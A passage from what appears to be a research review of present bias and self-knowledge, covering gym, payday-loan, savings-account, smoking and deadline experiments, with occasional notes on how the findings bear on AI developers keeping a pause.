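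Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. They predicted almost none of this difference. In one version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin estimated from individual results that participants understood only 9 to 18 percent of their present bias.

Cerrone and colleagues (2026) question that estimate's assumption that people are equally present-biased about effort and money. Their three-day online experiment separated the effect of immediate work from that of immediate pay. For effort, they estimated a β of 0.70 and a β̂ of 0.80. When they analysed the same data under the older assumption, the two values were 0.71 and 0.74, so the assumption made participants look more self-aware than they were.

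Cerrone and colleagues' main analysis covered only 80 people, and the gap between 0.70 and 0.80 was not statistically significant. Their participants also predicted only a day ahead, which may be easier than predicting a week ahead.

For money, Cerrone and colleagues estimated a β of 0.95, which was not statistically distinguishable from no present bias. Much of what a developer gives up during an AI pause is revenue, so estimates of β from exercise or tedious work may exaggerate how strongly present bias would affect its decisions about pausing.

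### Borrowers who predicted well

In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman found much more accurate self-prediction among customers of a payday lender, which makes small, short-term loans at very high interest rates. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, but the rest were right on average. Carrera and colleagues report the study's estimates as 0.74 for β and 0.77 for β̂, which means that the borrowers were present-biased but foresaw nearly all of their bias.

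By contrast, an earlier study of payday borrowers, Skiba and Tobacman (2008), estimated a β of 0.53 and a β̂ of 0.90, according to Acland and Levy. But the same model implied that borrowers valued a benefit a year away at less than half its immediate worth, even before accounting for present bias. Acland and Levy suspect that either the borrowers were unusually impatient or the model left out something important about payday lending. The later study is stronger evidence on this point because it used borrowers' own statements of what they expected to do.

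Experience may explain why most of these borrowers predicted well, but the gym members also had experience and still predicted badly. One possible reason is that an unpaid debt reminds borrowers that they failed to repay, while gym members have no similar reminder of a missed visit.

### Other explanations for over-prediction

A prediction can be too high for reasons other than naivete about present bias. In their 2018 review, Ericson and Laibson listed as an open question how much people underestimate their own procrastination because of naivete, and how much because of limited memory or overconfidence about the effort a task will take.

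Unforeseen events such as illness or extra work can explain why people go to the gym less often than they predict, on average, only if people systematically underestimate how busy they will be. Ordinary surprises should sometimes make exercise easier than expected, so they can't by themselves make the average prediction too high.

Both groups in Acland and Levy's study lowered their predictions of their own gym attendance between the start of the semester and several weeks into it, probably because they had realised how little time they had.

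In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) designed a two-week experiment to separate present bias from optimism about free time. In the morning, participants divided a set of tasks between later that day and two days afterwards. In the evening, they could put off more work, unless they had agreed to do extra tasks in exchange for being held to the morning's plan. Before the second week, the researchers told some participants how much work they had put off in the first week and how inaccurately they had predicted their own bedtimes.

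Participants whose only problem was present bias would already have known how busy they would be. The information might make them want more commitment, but it shouldn't change how they divided the work. Participants who had been too optimistic about their free time should plan more realistically and put off less work.

Breig and colleagues found both reactions. Of the participants who had changed their plans in the first week, the researchers classified 25 percent as showing present bias alone, 39 percent as showing optimism alone and 21 percent as showing both. The other 15 percent fitted neither explanation. These shares are rough, because the researchers classified each person by comparing them with a similar participant who had not received the information. But the results suggest that some of what other studies measure as naivete may be optimism about free time.

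Optimism about free time doesn't seem to explain all of the over-prediction in Carrera and colleagues' study. Learning about past over-prediction lowered members' forecasts and also made them more willing to pay for extra motivation. If they had only misjudged their free time, it should have lowered their forecasts without making them more willing to pay.

People may also be more optimistic about themselves than about others. *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2024) estimated an actual β of 0.82 in an online experiment with tedious tasks. Participants expected other people to have a β of 0.87, which is nearly right, but their predictions about themselves implied a β̂ of 1.03, or no present bias. Those with the largest difference between the two predictions also tended to be more optimistic about how much they would enjoy the tasks and how much time they would have. If the same pattern holds in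 policymaking, legislators might predict a developer's reluctance to keep a pause better than the developer does.

Another possibility is that people tell researchers what they hope to do. Carrera and colleagues left room for such wishful answers by not paying members for accurate predictions, because members could then have predicted a high number to give themselves a reason to go. But the researchers also asked members to state a goal, and the goals were generally higher than the predictions, which suggests that members could tell the two apart. Wishful answers also can't explain why DellaVigna and Malmendier's members paid for visits they didn't make.

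Forgetting may help explain why people remain naive despite experience. In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024) used data on Carrera and colleagues' gym members, who had also estimated their past attendance. Members had gone to the gym on 23 percent of days on average, but their estimates were about nine percentage points higher. They were also more likely to remember days when they had gone than days when they hadn't.

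Members who exaggerated their past attendance the most foresaw only about 25 percent of their present bias, while the others foresaw about 50 percent. The two groups had nearly the same present bias (β). Those who exaggerated the most would pay $0.97 per extra visit for motivation to attend, and the others would pay $2.53. Sial and colleagues conclude that optimism about free time or about how much trouble it would be to go cannot explain all of these patterns.

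Selective memory is a partial answer to Ali's argument that people learn their true β from experience. Sial and colleagues show that if people are more likely to remember their successes, and don't realise how selective their memory is, their memories can keep confirming a mistaken belief indefinitely. Their evidence doesn't prove that bad memory causes naivete, because people who already overestimate themselves may fill the gaps in their memory to match.

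### The range of estimates

Carrera and colleagues also list estimates from three health studies, on buying insecticide-treated bed nets (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2020), treating high blood pressure (Bai and colleagues, 2021) and trying to stop smoking (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019). The table includes these with the other estimates, and its last column gives the share of present bias that people foresaw, (1 − β̂) ÷ (1 − β).

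| Study | Behaviour | β | β̂ | β̂ − β | Share foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | Buying bed nets | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 39% |
| Bai and colleagues | Treating high blood pressure | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 32% |
| Skiba and Tobacman | Payday borrowing | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 21% |
| Carrera and colleagues | Going to the gym | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 36% |
| Chaloupka and colleagues | Stopping smoking | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 45% |
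| Cerrone and colleagues | Tedious tasks | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 67% |
| Allcott and colleagues | Payday borrowing | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 88% |
| Fedyk | Tedious tasks | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.21 | None |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Tedious tasks | 0.83 | About 1 | About 0.17 | Little or none |

In every study, people on average underestimated their present bias, but the size of the error varied widely. A planner who made errors of these sizes about a pause with a delayed harm of 100 would set the exit cost 3 to 43 too low.

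People with a strong present bias can foresee a larger share of it than people with a mild one. Patients in Bai and colleagues' study had a severe bias and foresaw about a third of it, while participants in Augenblick and Rabin's study had a mild bias and foresaw almost none of it. The patients' error was still more than twice as large, because their bias was so much stronger.

Differences in method account for some of the variation. For example, Bai and colleagues inferred β̂ from the commitments people chose, while Carrera and colleagues used predictions and the value people put on rewards. A meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) pooled many experiments on present bias and found more of it for effort than for money, but it did not cover β̂. The average of the nine gaps in the table would therefore be a poor guide to the error in a new setting, even for individuals.

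## How strong a commitment people choose: savings penalties and self-set deadlines

In theory, people who underestimate their present bias will choose commitments that are too weak and then break them. Researchers have tested this by letting people set their own penalties, stakes and deadlines. In the most detailed of these experiments, the one John built a model to explain, savers in the Philippines chose the penalty they would pay if they fell behind.

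### A savings account with a self-chosen penalty

John worked with a small rural bank in Mindanao, in the southern Philippines. Surveyors went door to door in low- and middle-income areas and recruited 913 people who managed their household's budget and expected a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs. Ninety-four percent were women. About a week later, a bank representative helped them write a savings plan with a goal, a date and a schedule of equal instalments. The median goal was 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a typical household earned in a week, and the median plan lasted 137 days. The representative also offered everyone a free ordinary savings account with 100 pesos (about $2.40) in it.

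John had randomly assigned the participants to three groups, without telling them that they were in an experiment. A quarter of them, the control group, received no further offer. Another quarter could open a withdrawal account, which locked their savings away until they reached their goal date or goal amount but did not require them to deposit more. The remaining half could open an instalment account, which made the savings plan binding. If a client fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the rest.

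Clients chose their own penalty when they signed, with a minimum of 150 pesos, about a day's wage, for goals below 2,500 pesos and 250 pesos for larger goals. The bank required an opening deposit at least as large as the minimum penalty so that it could collect that amount. It took the deposit a week after the signing, so clients didn't have to give up any money when they chose their terms.

The contract also let clients miss up to two instalments and catch up later for a small fee, or pay ahead in good weeks. The bank would waive the penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move out of the area, but no client claimed this exemption in the six months that John observed.

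The bank offered the instalment account to 423 people, and 114 (27 percent) opened one. Eighty percent of these clients chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed. Fifty-one completed their plans, and 63 (55 percent) defaulted.

Average savings still rose. By their goal dates, people in the instalment group had saved an average of 429 pesos more at the bank than the control group, who had saved 27 pesos. The instalment group's average is net of penalties and includes people who turned the account down. The withdrawal account raised average savings by 148 pesos.

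The average covers both the successful clients, who reached goals of between 950 and 7,150 pesos, and the clients who defaulted, 31 of whom lost everything they had deposited.

The 150-peso minimum penalty makes the clients' choices harder to interpret. Some clients may have wanted a smaller one, and some people may have refused the account because even 150 pesos seemed too much to risk. The experiment shows that few people wanted a large penalty, but not how small a penalty people would have chosen without a minimum.

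### Bad luck or bad forecasts

A saver may choose a sensible penalty, fall ill and default anyway. John argues that such bad luck is not the general explanation, mainly because of when clients defaulted. If the defaults came from misfortune that was equally likely every week, about the same share of the remaining clients would drop out each week. But 35 of the 63 clients who defaulted paid nothing after the opening deposit, and another 8 made only one more payment. Only 10 lasted more than five instalments.

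About 31 percent of all clients defaulted immediately after opening the account. At the end of the study, John asked participants about 17 kinds of emergency, including illness, job loss and flood damage. Their answers implied an average of one emergency every 36 weeks, far too few to explain so many early defaults.

Differences in how often households have emergencies probably don't explain the early defaults. Clients with more emergencies would tend to drop out first, but many clients would have needed an emergency more often than every three or four weeks, and even the unluckiest client reported only about one every eight weeks. People who knew they were prone to emergencies also had reason to avoid the account, but John found no sign that they did. The tropical storm that struck the region in December 2012 can't explain the 41 accounts that had defaulted by then.

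Bad luck probably caused some of the defaults, since clients who reported more emergencies were somewhat more likely to default, but it can't account for most of them.

The other clients' mistake is harder to identify. Clients with little say over household spending defaulted more often, although they had been no less likely to open the account. Some of them may not have foreseen how much their families would object to setting money aside each week. Participants in general also overestimated their future income, and those who opened the account did so more than those who declined. However, the clients who defaulted had not been significantly more optimistic about their income than those who succeeded.

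A saver who understood their present bias perfectly could therefore still have made a commitment that failed, because they misjudged their income or their family. John needed to measure savers' self-knowledge to show that naivete about present bias played a part.

### What savers knew about themselves

Before the bank offered any accounts, John asked participants two sets of questions. In the first set, they chose between 200 pesos now and a different amount, usually larger, in a month. They then made the same choice with the payments due in one month and two months. John counted people as present-biased if they demanded more to wait a month starting today than to wait a month starting later. About 17 percent of participants did.

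In the second set, participants imagined winning ten certificates for lavish restaurant meals, valid for two years. They said how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. A large gap between the two numbers suggested that a person expected to struggle with temptation. John treated present-biased people who reported a large gap as relatively sophisticated, and those who reported a small one as relatively naive.

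Sophisticated people were less likely to open the instalment account, and less likely to open it and then default. Among present-biased participants, each extra certificate in the gap lowered the chance of opening the account by roughly 7 percentage points.

Those who did open an account chose higher penalties. Among clients who reported no gap, the present-biased chose penalties about 76 pesos lower than the rest. Among clients who reported a gap of four certificates, the present-biased chose penalties about 47 pesos higher than the rest. Both results fit the model's prediction that people who see their bias clearly will either choose an effective penalty or not open an account, while those who see only part of it will accept a weak penalty.

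After the savings period, John invited the clients to sign up for a second round, which required paperwork but no money. Seventy-one percent of those who had defaulted declined, compared with 35 percent of those who had succeeded. Present-biased clients who had reported little temptation were particularly unlikely to sign up again. This supports Ali's argument that people can learn about their self-control from experience, although these clients learned only after paying the penalty.

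The measure of self-knowledge is weak, however. Participants who showed present bias in the money questions reported no more temptation than anyone else, though one would expect people with even a little insight into their bias to report more. John suggests this may be because the two sets of questions concern different things, money and meals, and both are imperfect measures. John also suggests that some people may feel strong temptation but resist it, so a large gap would reflect the effort of self-control rather than awareness of a bias. Another 36 percent of participants always chose the earlier payment, so the money questions couldn't be used to tell whether they were present-biased.

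The samples are also small. Only about 14 of the clients who defaulted (22 percent) counted as present-biased, and about 12 of those 14 reported less temptation than the median participant. The result for penalties comes from 109 clients. Most of them chose the minimum penalty, which depended on whether their savings goal was above or below 2,500 pesos, so part of the variation in penalties reflects the size of the goal.

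The early defaults are good evidence that many clients misjudged something about the commitment, but the evidence that they misjudged their own present bias is only suggestive.

### Do people elsewhere choose weak commitments?

The withdrawal account copied one that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin had tested with another Mindanao bank in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). Clients could choose between two forms of the account. One released their savings on a fixed date, however little they had deposited. The other released the money only when the balance reached a set amount, so a client who stopped depositing before then could not get it back. Only 62 of the 202 clients who opened the account chose the stricter form.

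Only two of the 202 arranged automatic transfers into the account, which would have spared them deciding each time whether to save. Many said they rarely used the accounts the money would have come from. By contrast, 167 paid a small fee for a locked savings box. Only the bank had the key, but they could easily have broken the box open.

Smokers who signed a contract to help them quit also started with small stakes. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) invited smokers in Mindanao to deposit money that they would lose if they failed a urine test for nicotine six months later. Ninety percent of those who signed up started with the minimum deposit of 50 pesos, about $1. They could add money each week, and the average balance grew to about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

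All 56 clients who failed the test had opened their accounts with exactly the minimum, while the 29 who passed had deposited an average of 71 pesos. Those who passed also went on to make about three times as many deposits. The most determined smokers may have deposited more, so this doesn't prove that a larger stake helps people quit.

The patients with high blood pressure, whose β of 0.37 was among the lowest estimates in the previous section, provide a more direct test of letting people choose. Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, offered villagers in the Indian state of Punjab contracts to pay in advance for doctor's visits. Some contracts required more than the normal fee and returned part of the money at each visit. The researchers set the payment for some villagers and let others choose it.

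Villagers who chose their own payment generally chose less than the researchers had set for the others, but the difference hardly affected attendance. Without a discount, 9.9 percent of the people who could choose their payment made at least one visit over six months, compared with 9.5 percent of those offered a fixed payment and 8.9 percent of those offered no contract. These differences were not statistically significant, so neither type of contract appears to have been strong enough to raise attendance.

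Office workers in the United States kept their commitments more often. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, paid employees of a large company to use its gym for a month, then offered some of them a contract for the next two months. Those who accepted chose how much of their own money to stake on a pledge never to go more than 14 days without a visit. The average stake was $58.

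The table compares take-up and follow-through in these studies.

| Study | Commitment | Take-up | Follow-through | What people risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, instalment account | Save in regular instalments | 27% | 45% completed the plan | Chosen penalty, mostly 150 or 250 pesos |
| John, withdrawal account | Leave savings untouched until a goal | 42% | 21% deposited again after opening | Access to their savings |
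| Ashraf and colleagues | Leave savings untouched until a goal | 28% | About 50% deposited again; 10% of those with a goal amount reached it in a year | Access to their savings |
| Giné and colleagues | Stop smoking | 11% | 34% passed the six-month test | All their deposits |
| Royer and colleagues | Visit the gym at least every 14 days | 12% | 63% kept the pledge | Chosen stake, $58 on average |
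| Bai and colleagues | Pay in advance for doctor visits | 14% without a discount | 23–38% made at least one visit, depending on the contract | Money paid in advance |

In every study except Royer and colleagues', most people did not follow through on at least one of these measures. But the measures differ too much to rank the devices. Visiting a gym once every two weeks is far easier than giving up cigarettes, and an easier task needs a smaller penalty.

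John lists other studies with a similar pattern. In commercial weight-loss bets, only 20 percent of participants won, and the average stake was $143. The clearest exception is an experiment with data-entry workers, who met 97 percent of the targets they set for themselves. They chose modest targets, and missing one halved their pay for the day.

The evidence is mixed on whether present-biased people are more likely to make commitments. Ashraf and colleagues found that women who gave present-biased answers to hypothetical questions about money were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, which suggests that some of them knew they were present-biased. There was no clear effect among men. In John's experiment, present bias alone did not predict who would open an instalment account.

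Royer and colleagues found signs that overconfidence increases demand for commitment. Among employees who exercised less than they wanted to, those who thought they had at least an even chance of reaching their target in the next month were about 10 percentage points more likely to sign a contract than those who were less hopeful. The optimists were probably overconfident, since none of the equally optimistic people in the control group reached their target. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and a second measure of optimism gave a weaker result.

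### Self-set deadlines

People who set their own deadlines can make the commitment too weak by choosing a date that is too late. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Ariely and Wertenbroch let students on a business course choose when to hand in three papers. The deadlines were binding, and a paper lost 1 percent of its grade for each day it was late. A student who wanted the most flexibility could choose the last day of the course for all three papers and still hand them in early.

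Most students gave up some of that flexibility by setting themselves binding deadlines. Giné and colleagues report that 37 of the 51 students (73 percent) did so, while John puts the share at 68 percent. According to John, all of them handed in their work on time. But students in another section, whose instructor had set evenly spaced deadlines, earned higher grades.

The two sections may have differed in other ways, which weakens this comparison. Ariely and Wertenbroch's second study dealt with this by assigning people to different kinds of deadline. They paid participants to proofread three texts and deducted $1 for each day late. People with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, and those who set their own deadlines found more than those with a single deadline at the end. According to John's summary of the study, the total delay across the three texts was eight days per participant.

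The results suggest that people know that they procrastinate but don't protect themselves enough, as partial naivete predicts. Another possible explanation is that people understand their bias but not how best to spread out their work. Someone who has never proofread a long text may not know how long it takes, even if they understand their own bias well.

Later experiments by Bisin and Hyndman found no reliable benefit from self-set deadlines. John reports that in one experiment, where participants had a single task, 31 percent of those who could set themselves a deadline did so. Of everyone given that option, 57 percent finished on time, compared with 46 percent of a control group. In the other experiment, participants had three tasks, and 48 percent set a deadline for the first. Only 37 percent of the group that could set deadlines finished on time, compared with 47 percent of the control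 group.

Different penalties for lateness may explain part of the difference. Ariely and Wertenbroch's students lost a small part of their grade for each day, so a student who chose too early a date could still hand in the paper. Bisin and Hyndman did not accept late work, and anyone who missed a deadline lost the whole payment of $15 to $20 for the task. A strict deadline gives people a stronger reason to finish, but it also hurts them more if they choose the wrong date. People may be more likely to misjudge the date with three tasks than with one.

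If developers resembled these students, they would do better with a safety review timetable set by a regulator than with one they set themselves. But the students only had to manage their own time and had no competitors who might gain from their delay.

### Stricter and looser accounts

When people choose the strength of their own commitment, researchers can't tell whether a stricter one would have helped the same people more. Randomly offering some people a strict version and others a loose one is more informative, but two experiments that did so appear to contradict each other.

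In *Loose Knots* (2014), Karlan and Linden compared two ways for pupils in Uganda to save for their education. Pupils with the strict account could spend their savings only on educational expenses. Those with the looser account were meant to spend the money on education but could withdraw it in cash. The looser account increased saving, and it also increased spending on school supplies where the researchers ran a programme for parents. The strict account had no detectable effect.

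In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (2020), Beshears, Choi and colleagues gave participants a sum to divide between an ordinary account and a commitment account. The commitment account charged some participants 10 percent for early withdrawals, charged others 20 percent, and did not allow others to withdraw early at all. When both accounts paid the same interest, participants put more money into stricter commitment accounts.

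The difference may be partly due to how much flexibility people had to give up. Beshears and colleagues' participants divided money they had just been given, and could keep as much as they liked in the ordinary account. Families in Uganda had to come up with the money themselves, and the strict account limited both when they could spend it and what they could buy. A family that might need cash for food or medicine had good reason to avoid such an account, even if it correctly foresaw its own temptation to spend.

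The experiments also measured different outcomes. Beshears and colleagues measured how much money people were willing to commit at the start, while Karlan and Linden measured how much people saved over time. An account that attracts more money at the start may not lead people to save more.

A preference for strict accounts can be a sign of self-knowledge. People who expect to withdraw their money despite a 10 percent charge have reason to prefer an account that bans withdrawals, because they would otherwise lose their savings and pay the charge as well. A ban also removes the risk of choosing too small a penalty. When the commitment account paid more interest than the ordinary one, strictness made less difference to deposits. Beshears and colleagues took this to suggest that some participants were naive or had no present bias, and so wanted the interest without the restriction.

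John's experiment, which also assigned people to accounts at random, suggests that what a commitment restricts can matter as much as how strictly it does so. People were more likely to open the withdrawal account than the instalment account, but it raised savings by an estimated 303 pesos per person who opened one, compared with 1,392 pesos for the instalment account. The withdrawal account stopped clients from spending what they had saved, but it did nothing to keep them depositing, and most never made a second deposit.

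An AI pause could have the same defect. A severe penalty for releasing a dangerous system would do little good if the danger arose earlier, while the developer was training the system or using it internally.

### When a broken commitment does harm

In theory, a person who breaks the plan and pays the penalty is worse off than if they had never committed, but in practice people can benefit from trying. Some of Giné and colleagues' clients said they had spent less on cigarettes even though they didn't quit completely. Others may have used the contract to make a serious attempt that improved their chances of quitting later.

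Bryan and colleagues cite estimates that only 4 to 7 percent of attempts to quit smoking succeed, so it isn't surprising that 66 percent of the clients failed their test. Passing doesn't prove that the contract worked either, since some smokers would have quit without one, and a client could pass by abstaining for a few days beforehand.

The same caution applies to contracts for gym visits. Royer and colleagues found that people who already exercised regularly were at least as likely to sign a contract as those who didn't. The regular exercisers could keep the contract without changing their behaviour.

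A better way to judge whether a commitment helps is to compare everyone who was offered it with similar people who were not. Giné and colleagues gave participants a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake. Roughly 9 to 15 percent of the control group passed, and the pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among smokers who had received the offer. The offer therefore increased quitting by more than a third, even though most of those who accepted it had failed.

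During the two months covered by Royer and colleagues' contract, employees who had been offered it were 9 percentage points more likely than the control group to visit the gym in a given week. Those who had received only the earlier payments for visits were 3 points more likely. In the version of the study published in 2015, Royer and colleagues still detected an effect several years later.

Ashraf and colleagues' savings account had a less certain effect. After a year, people offered the account had saved an average of 411 pesos more than the control group. The bank had also visited a third group simply to encourage them to save, and the difference from that group was smaller and not statistically significant. But people offered the account were about 6 percentage points more likely than the third group to have increased their savings by at least a fifth.

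An offer that helps people on average can still harm many of them. The 63 clients who defaulted in John's experiment paid a total of 11,370 pesos in penalties, equal to 223 pesos for each of the 51 who succeeded. If reaching the goal was worth more than that to each successful client, they could in principle have compensated the others and still been better off. But nobody did, and the 31 clients who lost all their deposits in the account got nothing in return, though they may have learned something about themselves.

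The case that the contracts harmed people is strongest in Bai and colleagues' study, because the contracts did not significantly increase visits or improve patients' health. Between 62 and 77 percent of the people who paid in advance never saw the doctor. Bai and colleagues calculate that each visit under the fixed contract would have to be worth at least 115 rupees to the patient to make up for the money others lost, compared with the normal fee of 30 rupees without a contract.

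They also used their estimates of β and β̂ to simulate slightly stronger contracts, and found that these would have caused larger losses. Getting more patients to the doctor would have required a much stronger commitment, so a small increase mainly raised the amount patients forfeited. Heidhues and Kőszegi's theory predicts this pattern for people who try harder to control themselves but still not hard enough. The simulation assumes that present bias and naivete explain the patients' choices, so it is not independent evidence for that theory.

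## Why people decline commitments, and why some accept them by mistake

Economists designed nearly all of the commitments described so far, and people rarely arrange anything similar for themselves. Laibson observed in 2015 that very little commitment had appeared in the marketplace unless behavioural economists or their students were involved. In a 2018 lecture, Laibson could name only a few examples, such as software that blocks distracting websites, alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand, and Korean consumers who turn down free credit.

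It is puzzling that people decline commitments, because those who know they are present-biased should want to restrict their later choices. In experiments, people accept commitments more often when someone else bears the cost. Carrera and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of demand for commitment. In those that imposed a penalty for failure, an average of 22 percent of people accepted when they had to risk their own money, compared with 47 percent when the researchers had provided the money.

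Demand for commitments also tends to collapse when people have to pay for them. *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) lists the few studies that charged for commitment. In an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 59 percent of students accepted a free commitment, but only 9 percent did when it cost $0.25. The clearest exception is a study by Casaburi and Macchiavello, in which 86 percent of Kenyan dairy farmers accepted a 15 percent lower price in exchange for less frequent payments, which make it easier to save.

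People live under many restrictions they never asked for. Laibson points out that employers and universities impose deadlines, progress reports and attendance rules, but don't mention them when recruiting. He suggests that naive people join these organisations because earlier members did well there, and accept the restrictions that come with membership. Low demand for commitment therefore doesn't show that restrictions are useless. An AI developer might likewise accept a strict pause rule as a condition of a licence it wanted, even if it would never volunteer for one.

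### Reasons to decline

People may decline a commitment because they have no present bias, because they are naive about their bias, or because even a small set-up cost outweighs the benefit they expect, as in Laibson's calculations. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell these reasons apart.

The remaining reason is the value of flexibility, which can be surprisingly strong. In the earlier gym example, each visit brings a later health benefit worth $10, and the trouble of going is equivalent to losing between $0 and $20, with every amount equally likely. Suppose a member can agree in advance to pay a $2 penalty if she doesn't go on a particular day. She would pay it later, so on the day she discounts it by β, as she does the health benefit. The table shows what this contract is worth to three members who predict different amounts of present bias in themselves.

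| Predicted β̂ | Expected chance of going, without and with the penalty | Expected gain from extra visits | Expected penalty | Net value of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (naive) | 50%, 60% | −$0.10 | $0.80 | −$0.90 |
| 0.84 | 42%, 50% | $0.06 | $0.99 | −$0.93 |
| 0.55 | 28%, 33% | $0.22 | $1.34 | −$1.12 |

All three should decline. On half of all days, going to the gym isn't worth the trouble even when judged by the member's own long-term plans, so she would often pay the penalty for sensibly staying at home. The contract looks worst to the member who foresees the most bias, because she expects to pay most often.

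Carrera and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for many kinds of uncertainty besides the one in this example. In one of their own examples, nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more wants any commitment, however strict, if the task has at least a 20 percent chance of turning out not to be worth doing.

The result is different when the task is certain to be worthwhile. If the trouble of going to the gym never exceeded $10, the member with a β̂ of 0.84 would gladly accept a penalty of $1.90 or more, because she would expect it to get her to the gym every time and never have to pay it.

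### Contracts to go more, and to go less

Gym attendance is uncertain enough that these calculations predict few people will accept a penalty contract for it. But many gym members accepted one when Carrera and colleagues offered them a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in four weeks. Members could not earn anything extra by accepting the condition, but 64 percent accepted it for 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16.

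Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite contract, which paid the $80 only if members went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. About a third of members accepted this too. This casts doubt on how economists would usually interpret the figures above, as evidence that many people know they have a self-control problem.

| Number of visits | Chose "at least" | Chose "fewer than" | Share of "at least" choosers who also chose "fewer than" |
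|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 43% |

A member might have a reason to want one of these contracts, but not both for the same number of visits, because each penalises what the other requires. When the threshold was 12 visits, about 21 percent of members chose both contracts, while 28 percent chose only the contract to go more.

Carrera and colleagues explain the choices by noisy judgement. To value one of these contracts, a member has to forecast four weeks of attendance, with and without the incentive, and weigh any benefit against the risk of losing $80. Most people can do this only roughly. If their errors are as likely to make a contract look too good as too bad, the errors cancel out in the average amount people would pay, but not in a count of how many people accept.

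Suppose only 5 percent of people would benefit from a contract, and 10 percent of people choose the wrong option, whether or not they would benefit. Of those who would benefit, 90 percent accept, which is 4.5 percent of everyone. Of the rest, 10 percent accept by mistake, which adds 9.5 percent. Take-up is therefore 14 percent, and about two-thirds of those who accept have made a mistake.

Noisy judgement also explains why members who accepted one contract were more likely to accept its opposite. Those who found the contracts hardest to value were the most likely to overrate both. Some members may instead have felt pressure to say yes or assumed that researchers would only offer something worthwhile, which would produce the same pattern.

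The members seem to have understood the question, since those who expected to go often thought they were more likely to meet the "at least" condition and less likely to meet the "fewer than" condition. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because only 3.5 percent failed an attention test, and excluding everyone who failed a test of attention or understanding hardly changed the results. Nor did people accept the "fewer than" contract only because they expected to meet it anyway. Members who expected to exceed the limit by several visits were nearly as likely to choose it as everyone else.

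Accepting a contract was therefore poor evidence of self-knowledge. A better measure is how much members would pay for rewards that got them to the gym more often, and this was only weakly related to whether they accepted a contract. Members who overestimated their future attendance the most were more likely to accept a contract to go more.

Members' choices also did little to predict who would respond to a contract. In the last stage of the study, the researchers randomly gave some members the 12-visit contract, whether or not they had said they wanted it. It added 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and 4.0 for those who had not. Of those who had wanted it, 35 percent still failed to reach 12 visits.

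Some acceptances may not have been mistakes, since more than half of the people who chose a contract to go more did not also choose one to go less. But this group showed no greater awareness of their bias than other members. The members were deciding about money the researchers had provided, and might have been more careful with their own. The savers in John's study in the Philippines risked their own money, but nobody offered them a contract to save less, so it isn't clear how many of them accepted by mistake.

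Judging a developer's self-knowledge from its pledges would run into the same problem. A company might sign a pause pledge because it foresees its own reluctance to pause, because it hasn't worked out what it would lose by pausing, or because refusing would be awkward.

### How better self-knowledge reduced demand

Carrera and colleagues also tested directly whether people who learn more about their bias want more commitment. Before asking for any forecasts or choices, they gave a randomly selected half of the members information about their own past attendance.

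In the first stage of the study, the researchers showed members a graph of their own visits over the previous 20 weeks. The graph had no effect on members' forecasts or on their demand for contracts. In the later stages, the researchers also asked members to estimate their average weekly visits from the graph, then told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week.

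The fuller version made members more aware of their present bias. It lowered the average β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78, while the estimate of β was 0.54 in both groups, so members foresaw about 49 percent of their present bias, compared with about 30 percent without information. But it also made them less likely to accept a contract to go to the gym more. Average take-up across the three contracts was 52 percent without information and 8 percentage points lower with the fuller version.

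This result contradicts the simple claim that people who know themselves better will commit themselves more. The evidence is particularly strong because the researchers assigned the information at random. If they had compared people who already differed in self-knowledge, other differences between those people could have explained the result.

Partial naivete can explain the result in two ways. One is the effect of uncertainty shown in the table above, where the member who foresees the most bias expects to pay the penalty most often. Carrera and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that the information made members less confident of reaching the target.

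In John's model, a saver who becomes more aware of their bias may also decline to commit because they stop accepting penalties that are too weak, and they would be better off for it. The gym members who declined contracts may have avoided a loss in the same way, since Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts left those who accepted them worse off on average.

The better-informed members were still interested in changing their behaviour. For each extra $1 of reward per visit, members without information would pay $0.66 more than they expected to earn from it, and the fuller version of the information raised that premium by $1.36. A reward pays a member for each visit and costs her nothing on days when she has good reason to stay at home, but the contract took away the whole $80 if she missed the target by a single visit.

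The result might have been different if members could have chosen their own target or penalty. But it suggests that warning lawmakers about their future reluctance could reduce support for a pause with heavy penalties and increase support for measures that reward developers for complying.

### Workers whose choices came to match their bias

People who have used the same commitment many times seem to have better grounds for wanting it. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which data-entry workers lost half their day's pay if they missed a target they had set themselves. The 13-month experiment involved full-time workers in India who earned a fixed rate for each piece of data they entered correctly. They could set a target only on randomly chosen days.

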